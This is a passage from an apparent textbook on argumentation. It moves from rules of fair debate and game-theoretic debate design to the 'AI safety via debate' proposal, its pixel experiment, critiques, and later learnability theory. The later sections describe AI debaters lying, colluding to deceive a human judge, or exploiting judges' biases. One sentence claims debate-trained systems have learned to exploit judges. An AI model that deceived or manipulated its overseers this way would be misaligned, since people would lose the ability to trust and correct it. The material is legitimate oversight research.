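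5. Do other experts agree with her?
6. What evidence does she base her opinion on?

A sceptic can reply that people need experts because they can't judge such things themselves. Olga may not be able to tell whether the engineer's measurements support her opinion. This limitation is real, but it affects some of the questions more than others. Olga can find out who pays the engineer, or ask a second engineer, without understanding brakes. She should be careful with the second opinion, because two engineers who rely on the same faulty manual will agree for a bad reason.

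The questions also help to separate learning from power, which Locke grouped together. If the brakes were faulty, a competent engineer would probably say something different. A film star paid to advertise the car, or an employer who wanted the argument to end, would say the same thing either way. Olga may give their opinions great weight, but they give her no evidence about the brakes.

*Fallacies (1)* forbids players to discredit each other but makes an exception for facts about a person that bear directly on the dispute, such as a witness's reliability. If Paul's only support for a claim is that his mechanic told him so, Olga may point out that the mechanic has lied before. Once Paul has shown her the test results, the mechanic's character no longer matters much.

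An appeal to authority can be illegitimate even when the expert is real. Locke's speaker goes wrong by making it seem insolent to disagree. Citing the engineer gives Olga evidence, but a speaker who then asks who she thinks she is, instead of answering her questions, is also trying to stop her from testing that evidence.

### When feelings are relevant

Appeals to emotion are hard to bar outright because some claims are about emotions or about what people ought to do. In one of the textbook's examples of a bad argument, someone denies that it is raining on the grounds that rain would spoil a picnic. The argument fails because disappointment has no effect on the weather. But if the thesis were that the family should drive somewhere drier, the children's disappointment would be a good reason.

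Pity, likewise, is relevant to whether a court should show mercy but not to whether the defendant committed the crime. The student's long nights of work are weak evidence of a good thesis, since hard-working students probably write better ones on average, but the teacher has already read the thesis and has much better evidence. The plea might be a good argument for an extension or a second attempt.

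This may help explain why people rated appeals to pity as only slightly unreasonable. They might have thought that a considerate teacher would take the student's efforts into account somehow, even if not in the mark.

Appeals to fear are harder to judge, as Schwemmer noticed. An official who describes what a flood would do to a town frightens the residents, and the facts may justify their fear. Van Eemeren allows speakers to combine emotion with argument, but not to replace argument with it. A listener can apply this rule by asking what reasons would remain if she were calm. If the river is rising and the walls are low, the case for leaving is just as good. If all that remains is the picture of drowning children, the speaker has given her no reason to think that a flood is coming.

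### Who enforces the rules

A rule against threats does not stop people from making them. Van Eemeren expects people to follow the code only if certain background conditions hold, and these may be missing when a worker argues with an employer. The code also gives the players no orders or prohibitions to use against each other, because these have no constructive part in a critical discussion.

The technical rules provide a modest safeguard, because a player has to concede only to someone who has kept the rules. If Olga threatens Paul and he takes back his claim, she hasn't won a critical discussion. But this helps only if they both recognise the threat. If she denies having made one, neither has the authority to decide whether she did, and they end up arguing about the rules instead of the car.

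The players could appoint a chair or a judge, but this seems to bring back the authority that the code was meant to keep out. The usual defence is that authority over procedure differs from authority over the conclusion, since a chair can stop a player from shouting without saying who is right. The distinction holds as long as the chair treats both players alike, but a chair who notices only Olga's interruptions can decide the result without ever mentioning the car.

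Letting a judge pick the winner creates a further risk that the players will put pressure on the judge. Van Eemeren and Andone, in *Argumentation and communicative practices*, define argumentation as an attempt to make a claim acceptable to "a rational judge who judges reasonably". Real judges fall short of this ideal because they have moods, loyalties and blind spots, which AI systems trained to win debates have learned to exploit.

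Schwemmer suggests a slower remedy, which is to revise the definition of rational argument when people find loopholes in it. Any definition may turn out to let some people extract agreement or ignore refusal, and the people on the losing end will then want to change it. The rules can be corrected this way only if those people are able to complain, and a successful threat stops them from complaining. Rule 1 therefore matters more than its place in a list of ten suggests, because a player who is afraid to speak cannot object to a straw man, an irrelevant argument or anything else.

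### Fallacies as breaches of a dialogue's rules

The idea that a fallacy is a forbidden move owes much to the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin. In *Fallacies* (1970), he criticised textbooks for defining a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, and then listing many fallacies that don't fit the definition. "The car is safe because it is safe" is a valid argument, since the premise cannot be true unless the conclusion is. Its fault is that it offers a doubter the very claim she doubts. Hamblin proposed studying such faults as breaches of the rules of a dialogue, and he built formal dialogue systems to do so. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst extended the approach to every stage of a dispute.

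On this view, the same words can be a fallacy in one dialogue and acceptable in another. In a negotiation over prices, a company may properly mention that it is one of the supplier's top clients, because the size of the account is relevant to the bargain. Saying the same thing in a dispute about whether the supplier's product is safe breaks Rule 1. So reasons for allowing threats in negotiations don't count against banning them in a critical discussion.

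It also means someone has to justify the rules. *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) takes up this problem, comparing van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules with an older set by a writer named Johnson, who advised people to reach "whatever conclusion seems justified by the evidence calmly considered". This advice appeals directly to the evidence, but it doesn't give two people who read the evidence differently a procedure for continuing the discussion.

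Van Eemeren gives two tests for a set of rules. The rules should help people resolve their differences by excluding the known fallacies, and the people who use them should find them acceptable. The ratings of threats and appeals to pity are relevant to the second test. Neither test measures whether the winners are usually right.

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel hoped to show that nobody who argues can consistently reject the basic rules. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* explains his central notion, the "performative self-contradiction", a claim whose content conflicts with something the speaker must presuppose to make it. An example might be "I have convinced you by reasons alone, and you'll lose your job if you disagree." But a bully who says "Agree or lose your job" isn't pretending to give reasons, so he doesn't contradict himself.

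The evidential argument assumes less, only that people want to learn something from the result. If they do, they have a reason to exclude moves that would work just as well if the thesis were false. An employer who only wants her workers to agree with her has no such reason. But if she wants to know whether the company's cars are safe, she has a selfish reason to let her workers contradict her.

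## Debates before a listener who can check only a few facts

A player who never lies can still mislead a listener by choosing which facts to mention. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, treat this as a problem of how to design the rules of a debate. The listener wants to side with the player supported by more of the facts, but has time to hear only a few. Both players know all the facts, and each reveals only those that help their own side.

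### Five facts and two arguments

One survey question gives a concrete version of the model. Two television channels, A and B, have fixed weekday schedules, and a respected expert has written a review for each weekday naming the better channel. The Proponent argues that A is better on most days, and the Opponent argues that B is. Both debaters have read all five reviews, but the listener has read none and has time to read only two.

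A state is one complete set of results, for example A on Monday, Tuesday and Friday and B on the other two days. The listener considers all 32 states equally likely. A player's only move is to present a review that favours his or her own channel. Players cannot lie, because the listener sees the review itself. A player who has nothing to present loses.

A rule sets who speaks when and which reviews win. A mistake occurs in a state if the side with fewer days wins when both players play as well as they can. If the result of best play is random, the probability of the wrong result counts as a fraction of a mistake. A wrong result counts the same whether the true score is 3–2 or 5–0.

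A listener with time for three reviews would have no difficulty, since they could ask one player to produce three favourable ones. With only two reviews, counting the evidence literally is almost useless. If each player presents one review, the score is 1–1 in 30 of the 32 states, and a listener who then tosses a coin will be wrong in 15 of them on average.

### How many states the best rules get wrong

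Glazer and Rubinstein found the smallest possible number of mistakes for three procedures.

| Procedure | A best rule | Mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|---|
| The Proponent alone presents two reviews. | He wins if both come from Monday to Wednesday, or if they are Thursday's and Friday's. | 4 |
| Both players present one review at the same time. | The Opponent wins only if her day is next to his, with Friday and Monday counting as neighbours. | 5 on average |
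| The Proponent presents one review and the Opponent answers with one. | She wins only with certain answers, listed below. | 3 |

When only the Proponent speaks, accepting any two reviews would produce ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two days favor him. The better rule divides the days into two groups and requires both reviews to come from the same group. A Proponent with three days in his favor must have two in the same group, so he never loses unfairly. He wins unfairly only in the four states where his only two favorable days are in the same group.

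The best rule for taking turns looks arbitrary:

| The Proponent presents | The Opponent wins only by presenting |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose the reviews favour A on Monday, Tuesday and Friday. If the Proponent presents Tuesday, the Opponent answers with Wednesday and wins. If he presents Friday, she answers with Thursday and wins. But if he presents Monday, she can win only with Tuesday's review, which favours A. He therefore presents Monday and wins, which is the correct result.

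The rule fails in three states. The Proponent wrongly wins when he has only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday. He wrongly loses when he has Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because the Opponent can answer Monday with Tuesday, and Wednesday or Friday with Thursday.

No turn-taking rule makes fewer than three mistakes. If some day had no winning answer, the Proponent would win wrongly in the five states where he has that day alone or with one other. A day with a single winning answer causes one mistake, in the state where he has just those two days, so a rule with fewer than three mistakes can include at most two such days. Of the ten states in which he has exactly three reviews, those two days let him win at most six, and each of the other three days adds at most one more. He therefore loses at least one state he deserves to win, which brings the total to three mistakes. With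 fewer single-answer days, he loses wrongly more often.

### Why the same reply can win or lose

If the Proponent presents Tuesday, the Opponent wins by answering with Wednesday but loses by answering with Thursday. Each review favours B on one day, so a literal listener would give them equal weight. How much a counter-argument should count therefore depends on the argument it answers, even when the facts are unrelated.

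This is because the listener can also infer something from her choice about the reviews she did not present. If the Proponent presents Monday and she answers with Wednesday, Tuesday's review must favour A, since she would have won by presenting it otherwise. The listener now knows three results instead of two, and if the other two days are equally likely to go either way, A has the majority in three cases out of four. If she answers with Tuesday, and both players otherwise present the earliest suitable day, five states remain possible and A has the majority in only one. A listener who works this out after the debate has no reason to abandon the rule.

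Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, compare debate with conversation as the philosopher Paul Grice described it. Grice argued that people understand more than a speaker literally says because they assume the speaker is trying to cooperate. A listener at a debate can't assume that, but can still draw conclusions from knowing that each player is trying to win.

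Under the best rules, which of two reviews prevails can also depend on which comes first, even though this seems unfair. Under the table above, the Proponent wins by raising Monday when the Opponent answers with Wednesday, and also by raising Wednesday when the Opponent answers with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule contains such pairs. A rule with only three mistakes has at most eight winning answers, and there are ten pairs of days, so in at least two pairs neither day answers the other.

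### Equal treatment of the first and second speaker

In this model, treating the speakers alike makes the result less accurate. When both speak at once, so that neither hears the other first, the best rule makes five mistakes, compared with four when the Opponent never speaks. Taking turns does best because the Opponent knows what she has to answer, so the listener learns something when she fails to give a winning answer.

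The turn-taking rule doesn't consistently favour either position. Between Monday and Wednesday, the first speaker wins, but between Thursday and Friday, the second does. Two of the three mistakes benefit the Proponent. Drawing lots for the first turn would share that benefit between the players but wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes.

Real judges rarely follow a rule designed this way, so the speaking order may sway them for no good reason. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the AI debaters speak simultaneously because earlier experiments suggested a bias towards the second speaker.

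*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows that the last speaker can have an advantage even when the judge reasons correctly about each fact but ignores why the players chose it. Suppose the question is whether a large building has an odd number of lit lamps, and the judge assumes that any lamp nobody mentions is probably off. Each time a player points out a lit lamp, the judge changes sides. If nearly all the lamps are lit, the last speaker can always win.

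Drawing lots for the order makes such a debate fair to the players, as Kovařík and Carey note, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. If the judge's final estimate would be 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, every answer between those numbers is an equally good choice for the players, and some of those answers must be at least 0.2 away from the truth. Kovařík and Carey suggest that when the order has a large effect, it should be treated as a warning that the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

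A listener can make many mistakes even when the order of the speakers has no effect. In the television debate, a literal listener would hear one review for each channel whoever went first, and would still make 15 mistakes.

### What people find persuasive

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge a reply by the argument it answers, and asked students at Tel Aviv University several questions. In the question about television, the other side has quoted Tuesday's review, and the student can reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's was the better reply.

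Another question asked students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals. The other side has shown that standards fell in Bangkok, and the student can reply by showing that they rose in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a second group of 62 chose Brussels. In a later question, a friend praises the musician on the far left of a band. About 66% of respondents preferred to reply that the second musician from the left was terrible, rather than the fourth.

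These were small groups at one university. The students said which reply they would choose or found more persuasive, but their answers don't show that listeners who think this way reach better conclusions. The model suggests they might. If the five days are arranged in a row and the Opponent has to answer with a neighbouring day, the rule leads to five mistakes, far fewer than literal counting does.

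People can state the neighbour rule in a few words, but the best rule needs a table, which Glazer and Rubinstein think is why nobody uses rules like it. The best procedure can also depend on the available vocabulary. If the listener can distinguish only between cities in the Far East and cities elsewhere, the best turn-taking rule requires an answer from the same group and makes seven mistakes. Letting one player present two cities from the same group makes only four. The case for hearing both sides is therefore weaker than the count of three suggests, at least when the listener needs a rule that people can remember.

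A listener can also deliberately judge evidence by an irrelevant criterion. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 genuine examples and the other has 8, but the politician can check only four from each. If the politician announces a preference for examples from countries with seven-letter names, the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

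Heckett and Conitzer use random choices to build a stronger version. Thirty-two examples form 35,960 sets of four, while eight form only 70. The politician marks some sets at random and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. For each pair of marked sets, a coin toss made in advance decides which economist wins. The economist with more examples will almost certainly have a marked set that beats every set the other can offer, so the politician picks the right side more than 99.99% of the time.

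That figure depends on a four-to-one imbalance in the evidence, and on economists who know each other's examples and can search an enormous list of sets. If neither economist knows the other's examples, the politician can rank all the sets at random and let the higher-ranked one win, which picks the wrong side about 0.2% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

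### Claims that the Proponent need not prove

Glazer and Rubinstein's counts all assume that players can make only claims they prove on the spot. Without that restriction, a listener can avoid all mistakes by checking a single review. The Proponent names three days on which he says A is better, and the Opponent wins only if she presents a review from one of those days that favours B. If A is better on at least three days, the Proponent can name three of them and win; otherwise, at least one of his claims must be false, and the Opponent can refute it.

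Glazer and Rubinstein mention this debate only briefly, because they were interested in how one argument counters another. It works far better with one check than their turn-taking rule does with two. It also relies more on the Opponent, since the listener will accept a false claim if the Opponent doesn't know which review refutes it or has some reason to keep quiet.

### Adding to the evidence or muddying it

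An Opponent in these games can only add facts, but in political debates she may also try to weaken the effect of the Proponent's facts by confusing the audience or persuading it not to listen. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) study what happens when the rules allow this in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*.

In one model, an accuser and a respondent compete for the support of citizens, some of whom need more convincing than others. The accuser first chooses what evidence to produce, such as which experts to call. The respondent sees his plan and then makes her own. She can only add to his information if the debate is constructive, and can only blur it if the debate is toxic. In a toxic debate, the citizens therefore learn at most what his evidence would have told them. Both parties commit to their plans before they know what the evidence will show, and the citizens know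 both plans.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an accusation is true, and the audience will side with the accuser if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. Each party wants only to win. If only the accuser presented evidence, he could arrange for it to look damning whenever the accusation is true and equally damning in three-sevenths of the cases when it is false. The evidence would look damning 60% of the time, and whenever it did, the audience would be right to put the chance that the accusation is true at exactly 50%. The accuser would therefore win 60% of the time, twice as often as the accusation is true.

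In a constructive debate, the accuser can guarantee that he wins 30% of the time by revealing the whole truth, and the respondent can limit him to 30% by revealing it herself. Neither can do better, so the truth comes out. In a toxic debate, the respondent can obscure the accuser's evidence until it is uninformative. The audience then still thinks the accusation has a 30% chance of being true, so it always sides with her and is wrong whenever the accusation is true.

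Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that this contrast holds whatever the citizens believed beforehand, if the parties' interests are strictly opposed or each cares only about its average level of support. The order of speaking then makes no difference. For other preferences, the answer depends on the ratio of how much the accuser gains from a little more support to how much the respondent loses.

| As the accuser's support grows, the ratio | If the respondent can only add | If the respondent can only blur |
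|---|---|---|
| stays the same | The whole truth comes out. | Nothing comes out. |
| falls | Something comes out, unless both parties prefer silence. | Nothing comes out. |
| rises | The whole truth comes out, under further conditions on preferences and public opinion. | Part of the truth stays hidden, unless both parties prefer full disclosure. |

They associate a falling ratio with democracies, where extra support matters more to a party in the minority, and a rising ratio with authoritarian regimes, where the majority gains more by crushing the remaining opposition. These labels are approximate, because the ratio describes only how much parties value support and leaves out courts, elections and the press.

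The good result for constructive debate also requires an audience that can absorb the whole truth. If the listener has time for only two reviews out of five, neither player can keep the other honest by threatening to reveal everything. A party that already knows the accusation is false may also plan differently from one that has yet to find out, although Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conjecture that their main results would hold either way.

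The distinction is hard to apply. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's examples of toxic argument include contempt, which the rules of critical discussion would bar because it takes the place of argument, but also criticism meant to show that the other side's evidence is inaccurate. When such criticism is correct, it adds information, and banning it would protect bad evidence from refutation. They call regulating speech on this basis "a scary proposition" and ask who would judge what is toxic. A moderator would often have to know whether the original evidence was sound, which is what the audience hoped to learn from the debate.

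## The 2018 proposal for AI debate

In the debate about television channels, a listener who could check only one review still avoided every mistake, because the Opponent chose which of the Proponent's claims to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems in much the same way. People can train a system by showing it what to do or by rating what it does, but neither method works when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A second system could point out flaws in the answer. Its criticisms may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange becomes a debate.

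### The protocol

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and each debater learns to win as often as possible.

The judge might be told to pick whoever said "the most useful true thing". The debaters are two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AI systems had already done in chess and Go. They are therefore equal in general ability, though one side of a question may still be easier to argue. After training, a user needs only the answer from the second step.

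Each debater is the Proponent of its own answer and the Opponent of the other's. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to play devil's advocate. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

The proposal's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii during the debate, she loses, because Bob's answer has beaten her first one. A rule against switching would be bad for two friends planning a trip, since Hawaii might be the best choice. In training, though, it keeps debates short, and the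 loss should teach the model to start with Hawaii next time.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The claim also explains why they want the game to be zero-sum. If the judge rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

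### What a judge can learn from one proof or one debate

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. They replace the human judge with a fast, error-free computer program. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions this judge can answer without help form the class P.

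If one debater gives the judge a proof, the judge only has to check it. A judge who could never work out a school's timetable can still check a finished one for clashes. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast judge can check. A single proof is less useful when the claim is that no workable timetable exists, because the obvious way to show this is to go through every possible timetable.

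A second debater can help with claims about every possibility. Take this statement, in which *x* and *y* can each be true or false:

There is an *x* such that for every *y*, (*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*).

The Proponent picks *x*, the Opponent picks *y*, and the judge checks whether the result is true. If the Proponent picks *x* = true, both brackets are true whatever the Opponent does, so he always wins. If he picks *x* = false, the first bracket is true only if *y* is true and the second only if *y* is false, so he loses whichever value the Opponent picks.

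The statement is true because the Proponent has a winning strategy, as in Hintikka's games. The judge checks only one value of *y*. That saves little work here, but with a hundred letters in place of *y*, going through every combination would require checking about 10³⁰ cases.

Longer debates add more alternating choices, and the order of those choices matters. For example, a Proponent who has to make *x* equal to *y* can be sure of doing it only if he chooses second. If the number of turns can grow as fast as some fixed power of the question's length, a debate played optimally before a fast judge can answer any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes a very long time. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

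| Who helps the judge | Class of questions | Comparable way of training AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | P | Copying answers that people give |
| One debater with a proof | NP | Rewarding answers that people approve |
| Two debaters with many turns | PSPACE | Playing a long game against an opponent |

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows a large question to a small one. Suppose the Proponent says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. He has to split his total between the two halves of the range, and he claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so the Opponent challenges the second. He splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and she challenges the count of two. He then claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is prime. She challenges the claim about 14 and 15, and he has to name the prime. He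 names 15, which the judge can check is divisible by 3 and therefore not prime.

The judge has only added a few small numbers and tested one for primality. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ in this way would take a hundred rounds instead of four. But the Opponent has to know which half contains the error. If she guessed every time, she would catch the Proponent in one debate out of eight in the small example and almost never in the large one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and later protocols are meant to handle false arguments whose faulty step nobody can find.

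The method of halving also has trouble with random events. Suppose the Proponent claims that a simulated coin came up heads a hundred times in a row. The whole sequence is extremely unlikely, but each toss is plausible by itself, so the Opponent can't point to a faulty one. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such simulations.

Computer scientists had studied similar games for decades. In 1981, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published "Alternation", which *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) cites. At some steps of an alternating machine, at least one choice must succeed, and at others, every choice must succeed. Similarly, the Proponent needs one good move and must survive all the Opponent's replies.

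*Short Quantum Games* describes a related idea, the refereed game, in which two rival provers with unlimited computing power argue before a fast referee. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), Chandra and Stockmeyer showed that such games can answer every PSPACE question even when both players see everything. Feige and Kilian showed that refereed games with many rounds can answer exactly the questions that a computer can answer in exponential time (EXP). Their referee can question the players separately, which makes it harder for a liar to adapt to what the other player says.

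The 2018 proposal's new idea was to train AI systems with such a game and have a person judge it. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", partly because those results assume a judge that is limited but never wrong.

### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough for a test, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw each full image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. The judge had already learned to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels.

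One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one nonblack pixel at a time, and neither could misreport a pixel. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. In the other, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one.

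| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, no digit named | Honest wins, false digit named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. The results in the last column therefore don't come simply from choosing between two digits instead of ten. The honest debater benefited from knowing the lie in advance, because it could pick pixels that distinguished the true digit from that particular false one.

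OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives an example. The image is a 5. The liar says it is a 6 and reveals the curve at the bottom, which both digits share. The honest debater answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. OpenAI suggests that the honest debater won because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the true digit than for a false one. Some lies were still easy, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This may be because the honest debater couldn't reveal a black pixel to show that part of the false digit was missing.

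The second speaker had an advantage. With four pixels and no named digit, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it spoke second and 51.0% when it spoke first. With six pixels and a named digit, the difference was only three percentage points. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could speak simultaneously or hold two debates in opposite orders. A judge who gives scores could also award one side bonus points, as Go players do to offset the advantage of moving first.

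The experiment supports the central claim only in a narrow setting. A search program chose each debater's moves by trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, so the debaters played close to their best without having learned to argue. They also couldn't invent evidence, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which evidence to show, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's games.

In a game for people, two players see a picture of a cat or a dog and may tell the judge anything about it, including outright lies, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it's grass behind a dog. The honest player replies that if it were grass, there would also be green above or below that spot, and the argument narrows until the liar has no plausible answer. The players seldom need to use their pixels. A liar's opponent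 could reveal one at any moment, so a player who leaves a claim about a pixel untested effectively concedes it.

Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found that the honest player usually won. OpenAI reports that the group usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. Later experiments replaced the picture with a text that the judge couldn't read.

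In both games, pixels served as a shared reference. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

### Whether people can judge like proof checkers

A human judge may be less reliable than a program at following each step of an argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge doesn't understand either statement, but may still see that a conclusion follows from three premises that both debaters accept. Alice can't reject one premise after another, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Having to make such a commitment would have stopped Bea, who met every answer with another "why?"

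"AI Safety via Debate" leaves open whether people can judge debates well in practice. A judge may reject a sound argument because its conclusion conflicts with a belief the judge already holds. The paper suggests training judges, taking a majority vote among several, or giving more weight to people who judge well. It also proposes keeping statements short to make manipulation harder, so that the other debater has a chance to expose an attempt before it succeeds. This works only if the other debater notices the attempt in time and the judge is still willing to listen.

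The researcher Richard Ngo defended the proposal in *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). He had initially expected AI debate to fail because human debates are a poor way to reach the truth, but he came to think that this comparison was misleading and that a game of Go was a better one. When two very strong players start from a given position, the result of one game is good evidence about the games they didn't play, because each would have chosen a better line if there were one.

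For a debate to work like this, a debater who loses on one point must lose the whole debate. People rarely judge each other so strictly, since human debaters make too many innocent mistakes. Ngo compares AI debaters to people who can consult a large team of experts before every statement, so their small errors would more often be deliberate. An honest debater might still lose by bad luck. Running the same debate many times would help with random slips, but not with a bias that affects the judge every time.

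In the comments, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked a simpler scheme, in which a person rates an AI's sentences from 1 to 100 and the AI tries to maximise its score. He argued that people can recognise good arguments only up to a point. In his view, human judgment developed in response to human persuaders, and a much more powerful search would find sentences that get high ratings by exploiting faults in that judgment.

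He compared this to early search engines that ranked pages by how often they contained a word. People looking for an omelet recipe got good results until advertisers filled their pages with the word "omelet". He also gave a numerical example in which a rating is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, but the variance of the error is ten times larger. An item with a rating of 11 then has an expected quality of only 1 and an expected error of 10. In less regular cases, searching harder may lead to the places where the rating is most wrong.

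Ngo agreed with all of this. He replied that debate should let people evaluate more complex arguments than they otherwise could. He expected it to fail eventually, but hoped that by then it would have helped researchers find a better way of making AI safe. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

Yudkowsky's scheme is an imperfect model of debate because it has no Opponent. An Opponent who searches just as hard can show the judge how a persuasive sentence misleads. This helps if the judge then recognises the trick. Otherwise, the Opponent's best strategy may be to use a trick of its own.

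Another commenter, William_S, suggested that people could judge single steps without seeing the rest of the argument. The steps of a mathematical proof needn't get harder as the theorem gets harder, so an AI that could offer only one step at a time would have less room to manipulate the judge. He didn't know whether arguments on other subjects could be divided this way.

Charlie Steiner objected to Ngo's comparison with Go. Everyone knows the rules of Go and how to score a game, and only the number of possible games makes it hard. People don't have an equally reliable way to score moral arguments, and a powerful search would find the weaknesses in the method they used. Steiner argued that if researchers had to correct those weaknesses first, they would already have done most of what debate was supposed to do. Rafael Harth replied that researchers might use debate only for physics and mathematics.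 Steiner agreed that this would make the questions more objective, but thought a clever debater might still find a way to cheat.

This objection is serious for the PSPACE analogy, in which every possible debate ends with a correct ruling. Ngo's suggestion to let debaters make testable predictions partly answers it for some subjects. He points out that science advanced much faster once people relied on experiments as well as argument. As in Giles's game, an experiment can settle a dispute that the judge would otherwise have to decide by impression. Experiments can't help much with moral questions or with predictions that would take decades to test.

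### Whether training can find the winning strategy

Even with a perfect judge, training might not produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues worried that two debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because neither was telling any. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Self-play had worked well in other games, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed it would settle on best play.

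Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most earlier theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will react. A model in training has to learn this from verdicts. In their version, the debaters face a series of questions. For each, the Proponent gives an answer, the two debate it, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know which kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and nobody tells them the true answers.

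In one of their examples, a winning strategy exists but the Proponent cannot learn it. Every question gives him two possible arguments, one that wins whatever the Opponent says and one that loses to the right reply. The winning argument varies between questions without any pattern, so if every question is new, he cannot use earlier verdicts to choose between them. On average he loses half the debates against a good Opponent, even though his answer is always right.

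In another example, the players debate the same yes-or-no question in every round. The judge rules for the true answer if the Proponent gives a good argument, and follows the Opponent if he gives a bad one. Suppose the Proponent starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the Opponent agrees with him. The Proponent wins, so he has no reason to change, and the two can continue like this forever.

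The Opponent's behaviour is optimal if she aims to minimise her worst-case losses, though it seems perverse. In the worst case, the Proponent uses the good argument every time, and the Opponent loses whatever she does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses she could have avoided, a measure called regret. An Opponent with no regret contradicts every answer she can defeat. The Proponent then gives up each losing combination of answer and argument, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right one.

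Even this measure can allow poor learning. In another example, debaters with the lowest possible worst-case regret get half the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The Proponent keeps guessing even after earlier verdicts have revealed the answer, because learning it wouldn't improve his worst case. He could learn it and still count as optimal, so the example shows a weakness in the goal but doesn't show that every competitive debater would fail.

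Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers try training debaters to cooperate. But their debaters share the goal of giving true answers, and nobody knows how to give an AI system that goal reliably. Irving and colleagues made the debaters rivals because systems with some other shared goal might cooperate in deceiving the judge.

A few wrong verdicts can also lead debaters to make many more mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct answer after each guess, a few false answers add roughly the same number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debates, the number of wrong verdicts instead multiplies the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge.

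They give a simple case in which cooperating debaters choose their arguments at random. A reliable judge gives the right verdict three times out of four, and debaters who follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge instead gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, the verdict is right in ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of all rounds, so the debaters can learn no more from it than from a coin toss.

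## Arguments too large to refute, and the debate protocols built to handle them

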